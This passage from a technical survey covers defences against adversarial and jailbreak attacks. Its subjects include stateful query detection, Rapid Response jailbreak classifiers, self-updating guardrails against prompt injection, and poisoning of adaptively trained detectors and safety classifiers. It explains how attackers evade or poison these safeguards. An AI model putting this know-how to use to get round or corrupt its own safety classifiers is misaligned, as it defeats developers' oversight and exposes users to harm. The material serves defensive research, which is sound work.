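Su and Balogh traced this odd result to the attack. The attacker knew the correct label and pushed the embedding directly away from it, so the direction of the push revealed where the correct label was. A much larger attack, which should have been harder to resist, raised ATAC's accuracy further, from 81.4% to 88.7% on six of the collections. An attack aimed at a chosen wrong label revealed less and reduced accuracy to 35.4%.

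Su and Balogh then designed two adaptive attacks and tested them on a different set of six datasets, where ATAC's accuracy under the ordinary attack was 76.7%. The first was meant to avoid triggering the correction, and it reduced accuracy to 24.3%. The second deliberately triggered the correction and used it to produce the wrong answer, which reduced accuracy to 7.2%. This was still better than an earlier defence, TTC, which kept only 1.3% under its strongest adaptive attack. Su and Balogh also point out that attacking ATAC takes over four times as long as attacking TTC, but at about 0.65 seconds per image, the extra time is unlikely to deter attackers.

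### Adaptation with a guarantee

A mathematical guarantee of robustness does not depend on how strong the tests are. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) extends randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, to a system that adjusts in several steps.

Their image classifier uses two noisy versions of each image. From the first, a network produces a mask that keeps the parts of the image relevant to the task and dims the rest. Applying the mask to the original image and adding new noise gives the second version. The classifier then classifies a weighted average of the two. The process is repeated many times, and the results are combined by a vote.

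The mask helps by reducing the number of colour values an attacker can influence. An attacker who can change each of an image's d colour values by at most r can move the image a total distance of at most √d × r. A mask that keeps a quarter of the values halves that distance, so the second look needs only half as much noise for the same protection. The classifier then receives a clearer image of the part that matters.

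The system guarantees its answer against any change of up to

r = (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) / (2√(d(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)))

where p₁ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the noise in the two looks. Two looks with σ = 0.71 give the same guarantee as one look with σ = 0.5, so the adjustment itself costs nothing in the formula. The attacker may know the rule for choosing the mask, because the proof covers the whole process as a single random function.

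Adapting to each input helps more when more of the image is irrelevant. On CIFAR-10 pictures, which have little background, the adaptive system was about as accurate as a fixed mask. When the researchers placed the same pictures on backgrounds nine times as large and used heavy noise, its accuracy was 56.3%, against 41.3% for the best alternative. These figures are for images that had not been attacked, and the researchers designed the test to favour adaptation.

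A more natural test was to detect whether the mouth was slightly open in photographs of faces. At one noise level, the share of images for which a correct answer was guaranteed against changes of 0.004 rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the guaranteed share rose by at most 1.6 points. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 26 seconds instead of 12.

These guarantees cover very small attacks. A change of 0.004, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, is about 1/255, an eighth of the limit in the usual CIFAR-10 tests. The mask also gives no comparable benefit when the limit applies to the total change instead of each value, because the attacker can then concentrate the change on the parts the mask keeps.

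### Longer reasoning in language models

Many language models also do extra computation on each input by writing out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The argument about F applies to them too, because the reasoning depends on text that an attacker may have written. The attacker can look for wording that misleads both the reasoning and the answer. Longer reasoning could still help if the model uses it to compare a suspicious request with its instructions.

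In January 2025, OpenAI reported that a variety of attacks on two of its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer. In many cases the success rate approached zero, although the models had received no adversarial training for these tasks. Longer reasoning did not always help, notably when it was ambiguous whether a request broke the rules, and some attacks worked by getting the model to reason less.

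As with image classifiers, the strength of this evidence depends on how strong the attacks were. Reasoning makes strong attacks harder to construct, because a model picks its words one at a time and a tester cannot calculate an exact gradient through those choices. A fair test would also let the attacker's budget grow with the length of the reasoning. Otherwise, a falling attack success rate could mean that the model has become harder to mislead, or only that finding a successful attack takes more computation.

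## Defences that learn from attacks over time

A defence that discards its adjustment after each answer handles the thousandth copy of an attack in the same way as the first. Other defences keep a record of earlier inputs and use it to change how they process later ones. A complete learning cycle has five steps:

1. Notice a possible attack, through automatic monitoring, an outside report or harm that has already occurred.
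2. Confirm that it is an attack, because many unusual inputs are harmless.
3. Generalise from it, so that the defence also covers versions with different pixels or wording.
4. Update the defence by changing a model's parameters, a list of rules or a store of examples.
5. Check that the updated defence still accepts ordinary inputs.

A system that skips the confirmation may learn to block its own customers, and one that does not generalise will stop only exact copies.

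A record of past inputs contains information that no single input has. One slightly noisy photograph of a stop sign could come from a cheap camera, but two hundred photographs of the same sign in ten minutes, each a few pixels different from the last, suggest that someone is searching for an image the model gets wrong. The record also shows the order of the inputs and the model's answer to each one.

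### Remembering queries

An attacker who cannot see inside a model can still find an adversarial example by trial and error. They submit an image, look at the answer, change the image slightly and submit it again. Some services return a probability for each class, which helps guide the search. Others return only a label, and the attacker may need tens of thousands of very similar queries.

In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed stateful detection, which detects attackers by the similar queries they send while searching for an adversarial image. The system stores a compressed version of each account's queries and flags the account if too many are alike. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the search over several accounts, so a later system, Blacklight, compares each query with earlier ones from every account. It converts pieces of the image into short codes and flags the image if enough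 of them match the codes of an earlier image.

Feng and colleagues re-evaluated these defences in 2023 and found that an attacker who adapts to them can evade detection and continue the search. To catch such an attacker, the defender has to flag queries that are less similar to each other, and will therefore flag more harmless ones.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tried to avoid this trade-off with a two-stage detector. It first groups similar queries, using secret random choices so that an attacker cannot easily tell which changes would make two queries look different. The threshold is loose, so the groups also include harmless images such as frames from a security camera.

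The detector then examines the model's answers to each group. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the probability of the original class tends to drift. The Ljung–Box test measures this kind of pattern:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries, rₖ is the correlation between probabilities that are k queries apart, and the sum runs over several values of k. The detector flags a group of at least 15 queries if there is less than a 2.5% chance that a sequence with no pattern would produce a Q this large.

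The researchers hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The table shows averages over five kinds of attack on two image collections.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries found | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: attack queries found | ImageNet: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
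| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The two-stage detector identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, while a full attack can take thousands. Most of Blacklight's false positives were camera stills, which made up 29% of the harmless images. A service that receives few sequences of camera stills would have far fewer false alarms.

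The stills were also shuffled, which would have removed any natural drift, such as a car slowly crossing the scene. But in a separate test that included stills in their original order, the two-stage detector flagged none of 300 harmless sequences. Lee and colleagues also tested the grouping stage against the attack from the 2023 re-evaluation. To avoid detection, the attacker had to alter the queries so much that the search failed. An attacker who knew about the second stage would also try to hide the drift in the answers, which is a different problem from making the queries look dissimilar.

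A defence can also slow an attacker's search by returning less useful answers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that slightly alters the probabilities a model returns, so that an attacker who follows them moves in an unhelpful direction. The most likely label stays the same, so the method does not affect attackers who use only the label. It keeps no history, but it could complement a defence that does, because a longer search leaves more queries to detect.

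Neither approach helps if the attacker develops the adversarial example on a similar model of their own. They may then need to submit only one image to the target, which leaves no pattern of suspicious queries to detect.

### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

People also use trial and error to look for jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a language model gives answers its developer meant to prevent. Once someone publishes a successful jailbreak, others can often reuse the same disguise for different harmful requests. A defence that stores only the original text would miss most of these new versions.

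In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) generate likely variants of observed attacks. After the developer observes a successful jailbreak, another language model summarises how it works and writes similar ones for other harmful requests. The developer then trains a classifier on these examples and on harmless requests, and uses it to screen what users send. The researchers set the classifier's threshold so that the update did not change the overall refusal rate.

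They tested this on three language models with six types of jailbreak, showing the system one example of each type. The updated classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6%, and of unfamiliar variants, such as a request disguised with a different code, by 93.6%.

Much of this improvement came from the generated examples. The average attack success rate over both sets was 12% with no variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per type. Another method, which had a language model write text patterns to block, also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example. It did considerably worse on unfamiliar variants, probably because a pattern depends more on the exact wording.

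Peng and colleagues left the first step of the cycle out of their experiment by assuming that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. Their check on ordinary use was probably too easy, because the harmless requests used for training came from the same public collection as those used to measure refusals. They also prepared the unfamiliar variants in advance, so these variants do not represent an attacker who studies the updated classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know the technique may find ways to exploit it.

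### Use in deployed safeguards

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the company's own account of using Rapid Response and describes the safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4. Classifiers screened requests and answers in real time, at first only for information related to biological weapons. Slower and more accurate monitors checked conversations afterwards. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to report jailbreaks and worked with companies that watch public forums and black markets for them.

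When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic ranks its severity. Its target is to strengthen the classifiers "within days to weeks". It lists generating variants as one of its methods, and cites the 2024 experiments as an important reason to believe rapid repair is feasible. The company also said that outside testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had identified effective fixes.

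Developers need to rank weaknesses because they cannot fix them all at once. For its later model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic drafted a scale from 0 to 4 to rate jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic can raise the rating if no quick fix exists.

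Anthropic deliberately set the Fable 5 classifiers to block some harmless security work, because a wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through. An update can therefore appear to succeed just by widening that margin, so the cycle needs a separate check on how many harmless requests are blocked.

### Safeguards that update themselves

With Rapid Response, the developer decides whether to update the defence. Newer systems automate more of the cycle. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that retrains itself when it receives unfamiliar requests. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) proposes a system that writes a rule after each successful attack. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks.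 *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores examples of attacks it initially missed.

| System | What starts an update | What changes | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard | An unfamiliar request | Some of the classifier's parameters | Not among its research questions |
| Hu and Hooi's rule memory | An attack that a judging model rates as successful | A list of if-then rules | Yes, by combining disguises to avoid triggering rules |
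| Self-Evolving Defense | A harmful action or answer, according to a judging model | A library of security policies | Yes, by revising requests after each reply |
| GuardrailAgent | An attack that passes the first check but fails the second, or a newly published attack | A store of examples and summaries | Partly, with paraphrases and instructions aimed at the first check |

#### Learning from unfamiliar requests

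AdaptiveGuard is a classifier developed with a toll-road company whose customer assistant uses a language model. An existing filter, LlamaGuard, had blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe requests but only 12% of the same requests in a simple encoding. AdaptiveGuard has 137 million parameters, compared with LlamaGuard's 8 billion, which makes frequent retraining practical.

To recognise unfamiliar requests, AdaptiveGuard converts each one into a list of numbers, f(x), and measures its distance from typical safe and unsafe requests:

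distance = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here μ is the average for safe or unsafe requests, and Σ describes how much ordinary requests vary around it. For example, if each request were a single number, with an average of 10 and a typical spread of 2, a value of 16 would be three spreads from the average. If a request is too far from both averages, the system starts an update.

In tests, AdaptiveGuard recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new type of jailbreak, while LlamaGuard needed four with the same kind of training. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard still scored 85% on familiar requests, on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms.

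The weakness of this design is that an unfamiliar request may be harmless. In the test, 96.8% of the requests it flagged were jailbreaks, but that share would probably be much lower for a toll-road assistant, which is likely to receive few attacks.

#### Learning from successful attacks

Hu and Hooi's system writes a rule only after an attack succeeds. A judging model scores each answer for harm from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a successful attack. The rule describes the disguise, such as a role-play within a role-play, and leaves out the harmful topic, so it can also apply to requests on other subjects. The system applies at most two rules to any request and keeps no more than four for each type of disguise, which limits their effect on harmless conversations.

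The researchers started the system with no rules and included the attacks that succeeded early on in its results. They report substantially fewer successful attacks across four families of jailbreaks, including when an attacker combined disguises to avoid the rules. Refusals of harmless requests did not rise as the memory grew.

Self-Evolving Defense arranges its policies as a tree, with general rules above specific ones. For each task, it gives the agent the three most relevant policies and the general rules above them. One test used a standard set of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. The defence cut the attacks' success rate from 49.0% to 0.42%, while the best of the other defences cut it to 3.7%. The agent completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks both with and without the defence.

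Le and colleagues also ran two attack programs that revised their requests based on the defended model's answers. The table shows how often each program obtained a harmful result.

| Model and attack program | No defence | Best other defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
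| GLM 5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

This is the best evidence among the four systems that learning helps when the attacker learns too. The benefit was very large on DeepSeek V4 Flash but only a few percentage points over the best alternative on Kimi K3. The attacks still succeeded 7% to 18% of the time. Both attack programs were general-purpose tools with a limited number of attempts, so an attacker who targeted the memory might do better.

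In Hu and Hooi's system and in Self-Evolving Defense, the judge runs separately but uses the same underlying model as the one it protects. If that model cannot recognise a certain kind of harm, it may produce a harmful answer and then fail to learn from it. A stronger or different judge would reduce this shared weakness. Any lasting memory also exposes the system to poisoned updates.

#### From 3% to 80% after 90 attacks

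GuardrailAgent checks each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. If the first check misses an attack but the second catches it, the system stores the request so that the first check can recognise similar ones. It can also collect published jailbreaks and summarise research papers about them.

To measure how well the system learns from its own mistakes, Chang and colleagues started it with an empty memory and no outside sources. Averaged over three runs, the detection rate of the first check rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after about 90 adversarial prompts. The system detected nearly all attacks that reuse a fixed text after a few examples. It learned much more slowly against two attack programs that rewrite each request extensively.

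With its memory already filled, the whole system detected 93.9% of attacks on one model, compared with 72.0% for the best existing filter in the test. It wrongly blocked 1.6% of harmless requests, while that filter blocked 0.1%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, the system would wrongly block 16,000 requests instead of 1,000. The first check also took 6.8 seconds on average, which is a long delay in a conversation.

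When an attack passes the first check, the system can learn from it only if the second check catches it. Among attacks that had drawn harmful answers from the unprotected model, the first check missed 13.7%, and the second caught only 15.9% of those. Out of 1,000 such attacks, about 137 would pass the first check. The second would catch about 22 of them, and the system would learn nothing from the other 115.

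The adaptive tests were fairly narrow. Adding instructions meant to confuse the first check did not reliably work. Replacing words with synonyms made requests less similar to the stored examples, but overall detection improved, perhaps because the new wording made other signs of an attack clearer. The protected models were also old and weakly defended, which makes successful attacks easier to find and learn from than on a current model.

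### What broken fixed defences imply

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences for language models. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

This result matters for defences that update, because each version stays fixed until the next update, and someone who finds a working attack can use it until then. Several of the 12 defences had also learned from collections of known attacks, as the Rapid Response classifier does. A high detection rate on attacks prepared in advance is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who studies its latest version.

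Updating a defence may still be useful despite this result. Nasr and colleagues tested whether attackers with large resources could break each defence. They did not study whether a provider would notice the attempts, or how long an attack would keep working after its discovery. If an attack takes hundreds of attempts, the provider may close the attacker's account before one succeeds. Even after a success, the next update may force the attacker to start again.

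A stronger initial defence leaves more time for updates. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 study of safeguards against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports that testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of trying to break the best version. A universal jailbreak consistently draws detailed answers to all the target questions, so this result does not rule out jailbreaks that work on some of them.

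### How much gets through before the repair

The value of a fast update depends on how many attempts arrive before it takes effect:

exposed attempts = attempts per day × days until the repair takes effect

At 200 attempts a day, a six-hour repair allows 50 attempts and a three-day repair allows 600. The count also has to include attempts made before the attack is discovered. If nobody notices the attack for ten days, the totals rise to 2,050 and 2,600, so the faster repair makes much less difference.

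The quality of the repair matters too. Suppose that every attempt succeeds before the fix, and that the fix reduces later successes by the percentages that Peng and colleagues measured. Over 30 days, counted from the first attack with no delay in noticing it, the results are:

| Successful attempts | Six-hour repair | Three-day repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 50 | 600 |
| After the fix, if attackers use familiar variants | 24 | 22 |
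| After the fix, if attackers use unfamiliar variants | 381 | 346 |

The faster repair reduces the number of successful attacks from 622 to 74 when the variants are familiar, but only from 946 to 431 when they are unfamiliar. Most of those 431 come after the fix, so a developer who already repairs within six hours would gain more from a fix that generalises better than from a faster one.

### When speed is enough

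Fast repair works well against many small harms. If each successful attempt produces one insulting message or one piece of spam, the total harm is roughly proportional to the number of successful attempts. Cutting the number that succeed before the fix from 600 to 50 therefore prevents about 92% of that harm.

Repairing a defence after an attack can also work when a serious harm requires many successful requests. Anthropic argued in 2025 that most ways a model could assist with weapons involve long processes and repeated interactions. Suppose a project needs 1,000 useful answers and the attacker can obtain 200 a day, so the project takes five days. A repair after six hours or three days interrupts it, but one after a week comes too late. A target of "days to weeks" allows both outcomes, so the most serious jailbreaks need repairs near the faster end of that range.

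Speed is not enough if one success can be catastrophic. If each attempt has a probability q of causing the catastrophe, the probability that at least one of n attempts does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at one in a thousand, the risk is about 5% over 50 attempts and 45% over 600. The faster repair greatly reduces the risk, but a 5% chance of catastrophe may still be unacceptable. With q at one in ten, catastrophe is almost certain even over 50 attempts. The system then needs protection that works before the first success, such as a stronger initial filter or restrictions on who can use the dangerous capability.

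Responding quickly does not help against an attack that nobody notices. A jailbreak that spreads on public forums is fairly easy to find, but one person who uses a private method sparingly may never trigger a monitor. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response works better if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-intentioned and use methods similar to those of malicious users. Paying for reports encourages well-intentioned people to come forward, but it cannot reveal a method that only a malicious user has found.

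## Attacks on the learning process itself

An adversarial example against a fixed model produces one wrong answer. If the model learns from the inputs it receives, the same example can also change how it handles later inputs, including those from other people. The attacker can do this just by submitting inputs, without access to the developer's records.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two goals for such poisoning. An integrity attack trains the system to let harmful inputs through. An availability attack trains it to make so many errors, typically by rejecting harmless inputs, that it becomes useless.

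One example of an availability attack targeted SpamBayes, an email filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. Training on spam filled with everyday words made the filter treat those words as signs of spam, and it then blocked ordinary mail. Such an attack can also let spam through, since a user whose filter hides real messages is likely to switch it off. Learned rules have the same weakness. In another case, false traffic caused a system that wrote its own rules against network worms to block legitimate users.

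### How far a detector can drift

A simple model shows how much influence an attacker gains. A detector keeps a running average, m, of the inputs it has accepted, and accepts any new input within a distance c of m. Each accepted input moves m a small fraction of the way towards that input. All honest inputs equal 0. The attacker supplies a share q of the inputs, each with the value m + c, the highest the detector will accept.

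Each of the attacker's inputs pulls the average up in proportion to c, and each honest input pulls it down in proportion to m. The average stops moving when the two pulls balance:

qc = (1 − q)m, so m = cq / (1 − q)

With c = 2, the results are:

| Attacker's share of inputs | Average settles at | Highest accepted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 2.11 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 40% | 1.33 | 3.33 |
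| 50% | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| More than 50% | No limit | No limit |

At 50%, the average reaches c and the honest inputs lie on the lower edge of the accepted range. Above 50%, they fall outside it and the detector rejects them all. Nothing then pulls the average back, so the attacker can move it any distance. Apollo's navigation filter rejected accurate LiDAR positions for a similar reason.

Honest inputs normally vary, which lowers the share of inputs an attacker needs to cause unlimited drift. Suppose the honest inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Once the average passes 1, the detector starts to reject the lowest of them, which pull the average down the most. The downward pull then weakens as the average rises, so an attacker who supplies more than a third of the inputs can move the average without limit.

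The limit of one half is similar to the majority limit for sensors, but an attacker who controls less than half of the inputs can do more here. If all honest values are 0, a 5% share of the inputs is enough to move this average beyond them, whereas a minority of false sensors cannot do this to a median. A share of inputs is also easier to obtain than a share of sensors, because the attacker can submit more inputs.

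Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved the same limit for detectors that average many measurements at once. They also tested it on recorded web traffic. After the detector had learned from 1,000 harmless requests, they calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need to control to make it accept each of 20 kinds of malicious request. The required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. These shares are small because the malicious requests lay only just outside the accepted range. In a simulation of one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

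### Learning speed and drift

The final drift does not depend on the speed of learning. Suppose each accepted input moves the average 1/n of the way towards itself, and the attacker's share is 20%. The average covers half the distance to its final value after about 87 inputs if n = 100, and after about 8,700 if n = 10,000.

Slower learning therefore gives people more time to notice an attack, but it delays useful learning just as much. If legitimate inputs moved from 0 to 1 without an attack, the fast detector would cover half the distance after about 69 inputs and the slow one after about 6,900.

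A detector that never discards old inputs is much harder to shift, because each new input counts for less than the one before. Kloft and Laskov compared this design with one that has a fixed memory, when the attacker controls all new inputs. If both start with 1,000 legitimate inputs, the attacker needs 5,000 inputs to move the average by five times the acceptance distance with a fixed memory, and more than 147,000 with an unlimited one. However, the detector with unlimited memory would respond less and less to real changes, which defeats the purpose of learning during use.

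### Poisoning a little more each week

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) is an early demonstration of gradual poisoning. The target was a detector that monitors a large computer network for unusual surges in traffic, such as a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. Every week, the detector relearned what normal traffic looked like from the previous week's data, excluding anything it had flagged as abnormal. The attacker sent extra traffic in advance along the route of the planned attack, so that the detector came to treat large swings there as normal.

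Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. After one week of extra traffic that raised the average volume on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. In a simulation of a slower attack, the attacker started with a small amount of extra traffic and added more each week. When traffic grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of attacks after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

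Removing abnormal data each week did little to stop this. At growth rates of up to 5%, the detector discarded only about 5% of the extra traffic, because it compared each week's traffic with a baseline that already included the previous week's poison. At 15%, it discarded more at first, but after about a month the share discarded had fallen to a similar level.

The gradual attacks ran on simulated traffic with the same underlying pattern every week. Real traffic from the research network Abilene changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that a detector cannot easily distinguish harmless change from poisoning. This is a general problem for adaptive defences, since they are most useful where conditions change.

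The researchers also built a more robust detector that measured variation with medians. Poisoning had little effect on it, and it was about as accurate as the original on unpoisoned traffic. The small model suggests why medians help: a detector that tracked the median of accepted inputs instead of their average would stay at 0 as long as the attacker's share was below half.

### When one image changes the answer to another

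Poisoning can also work within a single batch of inputs. Engineers use test-time adaptation to keep a model accurate when conditions change, for example when fog or a new camera alters its images. As in Dent, the model adjusts some of its parameters to the unlabelled images it is about to classify. A shared service may put images from several users into one batch.

Many of these models rescale their intermediate values using the whole batch:

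z = (h − μ) / σ

Here h is a value the network has calculated for one image, μ is the average of that value over the batch, and σ is its spread. If h is 3 for one user's image and the batch has an average of 1 and a spread of 1, the rescaled value is 2. If an attacker then fills half the batch with images whose values average 3 with the same spread, the batch average rises to 2 and the overall spread to about 1.41. The rescaled value for the user's image falls to 0.71, although the image has not changed. The attacker's images also influence the parameter adjustment, which applies to the whole batch.

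Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to study this kind of attack. They showed that altering a few inputs could change a model's answers to other, unaltered inputs. As partial remedies, they explored starting from an adversarially trained model and estimating μ and σ with methods that resist extreme values.

Their attacker had full knowledge of the model and access to other users' data. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that real attackers would rarely know the current parameters, because these keep changing, and that tests should count every input the attacker submits, altered or not.

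#### An attack on selected images

Earlier targeted attacks usually affected every image of one class, so a sudden rise in one label could reveal them. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an attack that affects only images carrying a chosen mark, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern. The model gives those images the attacker's label, while the mix of its other answers stays close to normal. The attacker knows the original model but not how it adapts, its current parameters or the other users' images.

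The tests used three standard collections of photographs degraded by effects such as blur, noise and fog. The attacker supplied half of each batch of 200 images and could change each colour value by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. The table shows how often marked images received the attacker's label, across five adaptation methods and two kinds of mark.

| Collection | Without the attack | With the attack |
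|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 2.8–3.6% | 79–96% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.1–1.0% | 67–93% |
| ImageNet-C | 0–0.1% | 88–97% |

Half of every batch is a large share for an attacker to obtain on a busy service. When the share varied evenly between 10% and 50% from batch to batch, the average success rate was about 60%. When it was usually near the bottom of that range, the rate was about 38%. Using a different network on CIFAR-10-C also reduced the success rates, to between 37% and 76%.

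Existing defences gave uneven protection. Two of the five adaptation methods, EATA and SAR, ignore images that the model classifies with low confidence, but the model classified the altered images with higher confidence than normal ones, so these two methods were about as vulnerable as the others. A defence that estimates the batch average with a median still let the attack succeed 72% to 84% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. The attacker controlled half the batch, so unaltered images were not a majority and the median's usual guarantee no longer applied.

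Another defence, which tries to remove suspicious patches from images, reduced the attack's success rate to between 51% and 66%. CoTTA, which averages the model's parameters over time so that no single batch changes them much, initially did best. It cut the success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack raised this to about 41%. Nguyen and Nguyen had not optimised the attack against CoTTA, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

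### Rapidly updated safety classifiers

Safety classifiers for language models learn over days or weeks instead of within a batch. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning 1% of the training data can badly distort a rapidly updated safety classifier.

In the small model, a 1% poisoned share would move the detector's average by only 0.02. Large classifiers have millions or billions of parameters instead of one average, so the small model is a poor guide to their risk. A low poisoned share is therefore not enough to show that an update is safe.

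### What the remedies cost

Developers can reduce an attacker's influence at each stage of the update cycle, but every defence also limits what the system can learn from honest users.

**Limits on each source.** If no account can supply more than 1% of the inputs used for learning, an attacker needs 20 accounts to reach a 20% share. This is a serious obstacle where accounts are difficult to create, but not where they are free. Kloft and Laskov note that generating even 5% of the traffic on a very busy site could be too expensive to be worthwhile. The limit may also slow the system's learning about a new attack if one honest customer encounters it first and supplies most of the early examples.

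**Trusted reference data.** A developer can mix new inputs with examples that people have already checked. Suppose half of the inputs used for learning are trusted examples at 0. An attacker who supplies 20% of the other half controls 10% of the total, and the drift falls from 0.5 to 0.22. But if honest inputs move from 0 to 1, the average will settle at 0.5 even without an attacker, only halfway to the new value, until someone replaces the trusted examples.

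A developer can also test each update on a set of known harmless inputs kept aside for this purpose. Kloft and Laskov propose that a detector that rejects too many of them should reload a safe earlier version and pause learning. In their formula, limiting false alarms to 0.5% keeps the drift caused by a 20% share at or below 0.51, close to the 0.50 in the small model. The safeguard prevents unlimited drift, but an attacker can use it to stop the learning by deliberately causing false alarms.

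**Delayed or reviewed updates.** Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting inputs for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from them, which allows a more reliable estimate of the false alarm rate. However, the delay also leaves known weaknesses open for longer.

Reviewers also need to compare an update with a suitably old version. Traffic that grows by 5% a week looks almost unchanged from one week to the next, but grows by 16% over three weeks. Comparing the update with an older version would reveal this growth, although it would also flag legitimate changes of the same size.

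A developer who discovers poisoning can roll the model back to a version from before it began, but only if they know when that was. Restoring last week's version does not help if the attack started three weeks ago. Going back further discards everything useful the model has learned since then and reopens any weaknesses that the discarded updates had fixed. If the developer keeps a record of which inputs contributed to each update, they can retrain without the suspect ones, but they then have to store users' data for longer.

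**Resetting after each input.** A system that restores its original parameters after every answer cannot drift. Resetting after each batch is weaker, because an attacker can still influence other images in the same batch. A service could put each user's images in a separate batch, but a user who submits only a few images would provide too little data to estimate μ and σ well. Resetting also removes any memory of past attacks, so it does not protect against the repeated mistake in Goodfellow's example.
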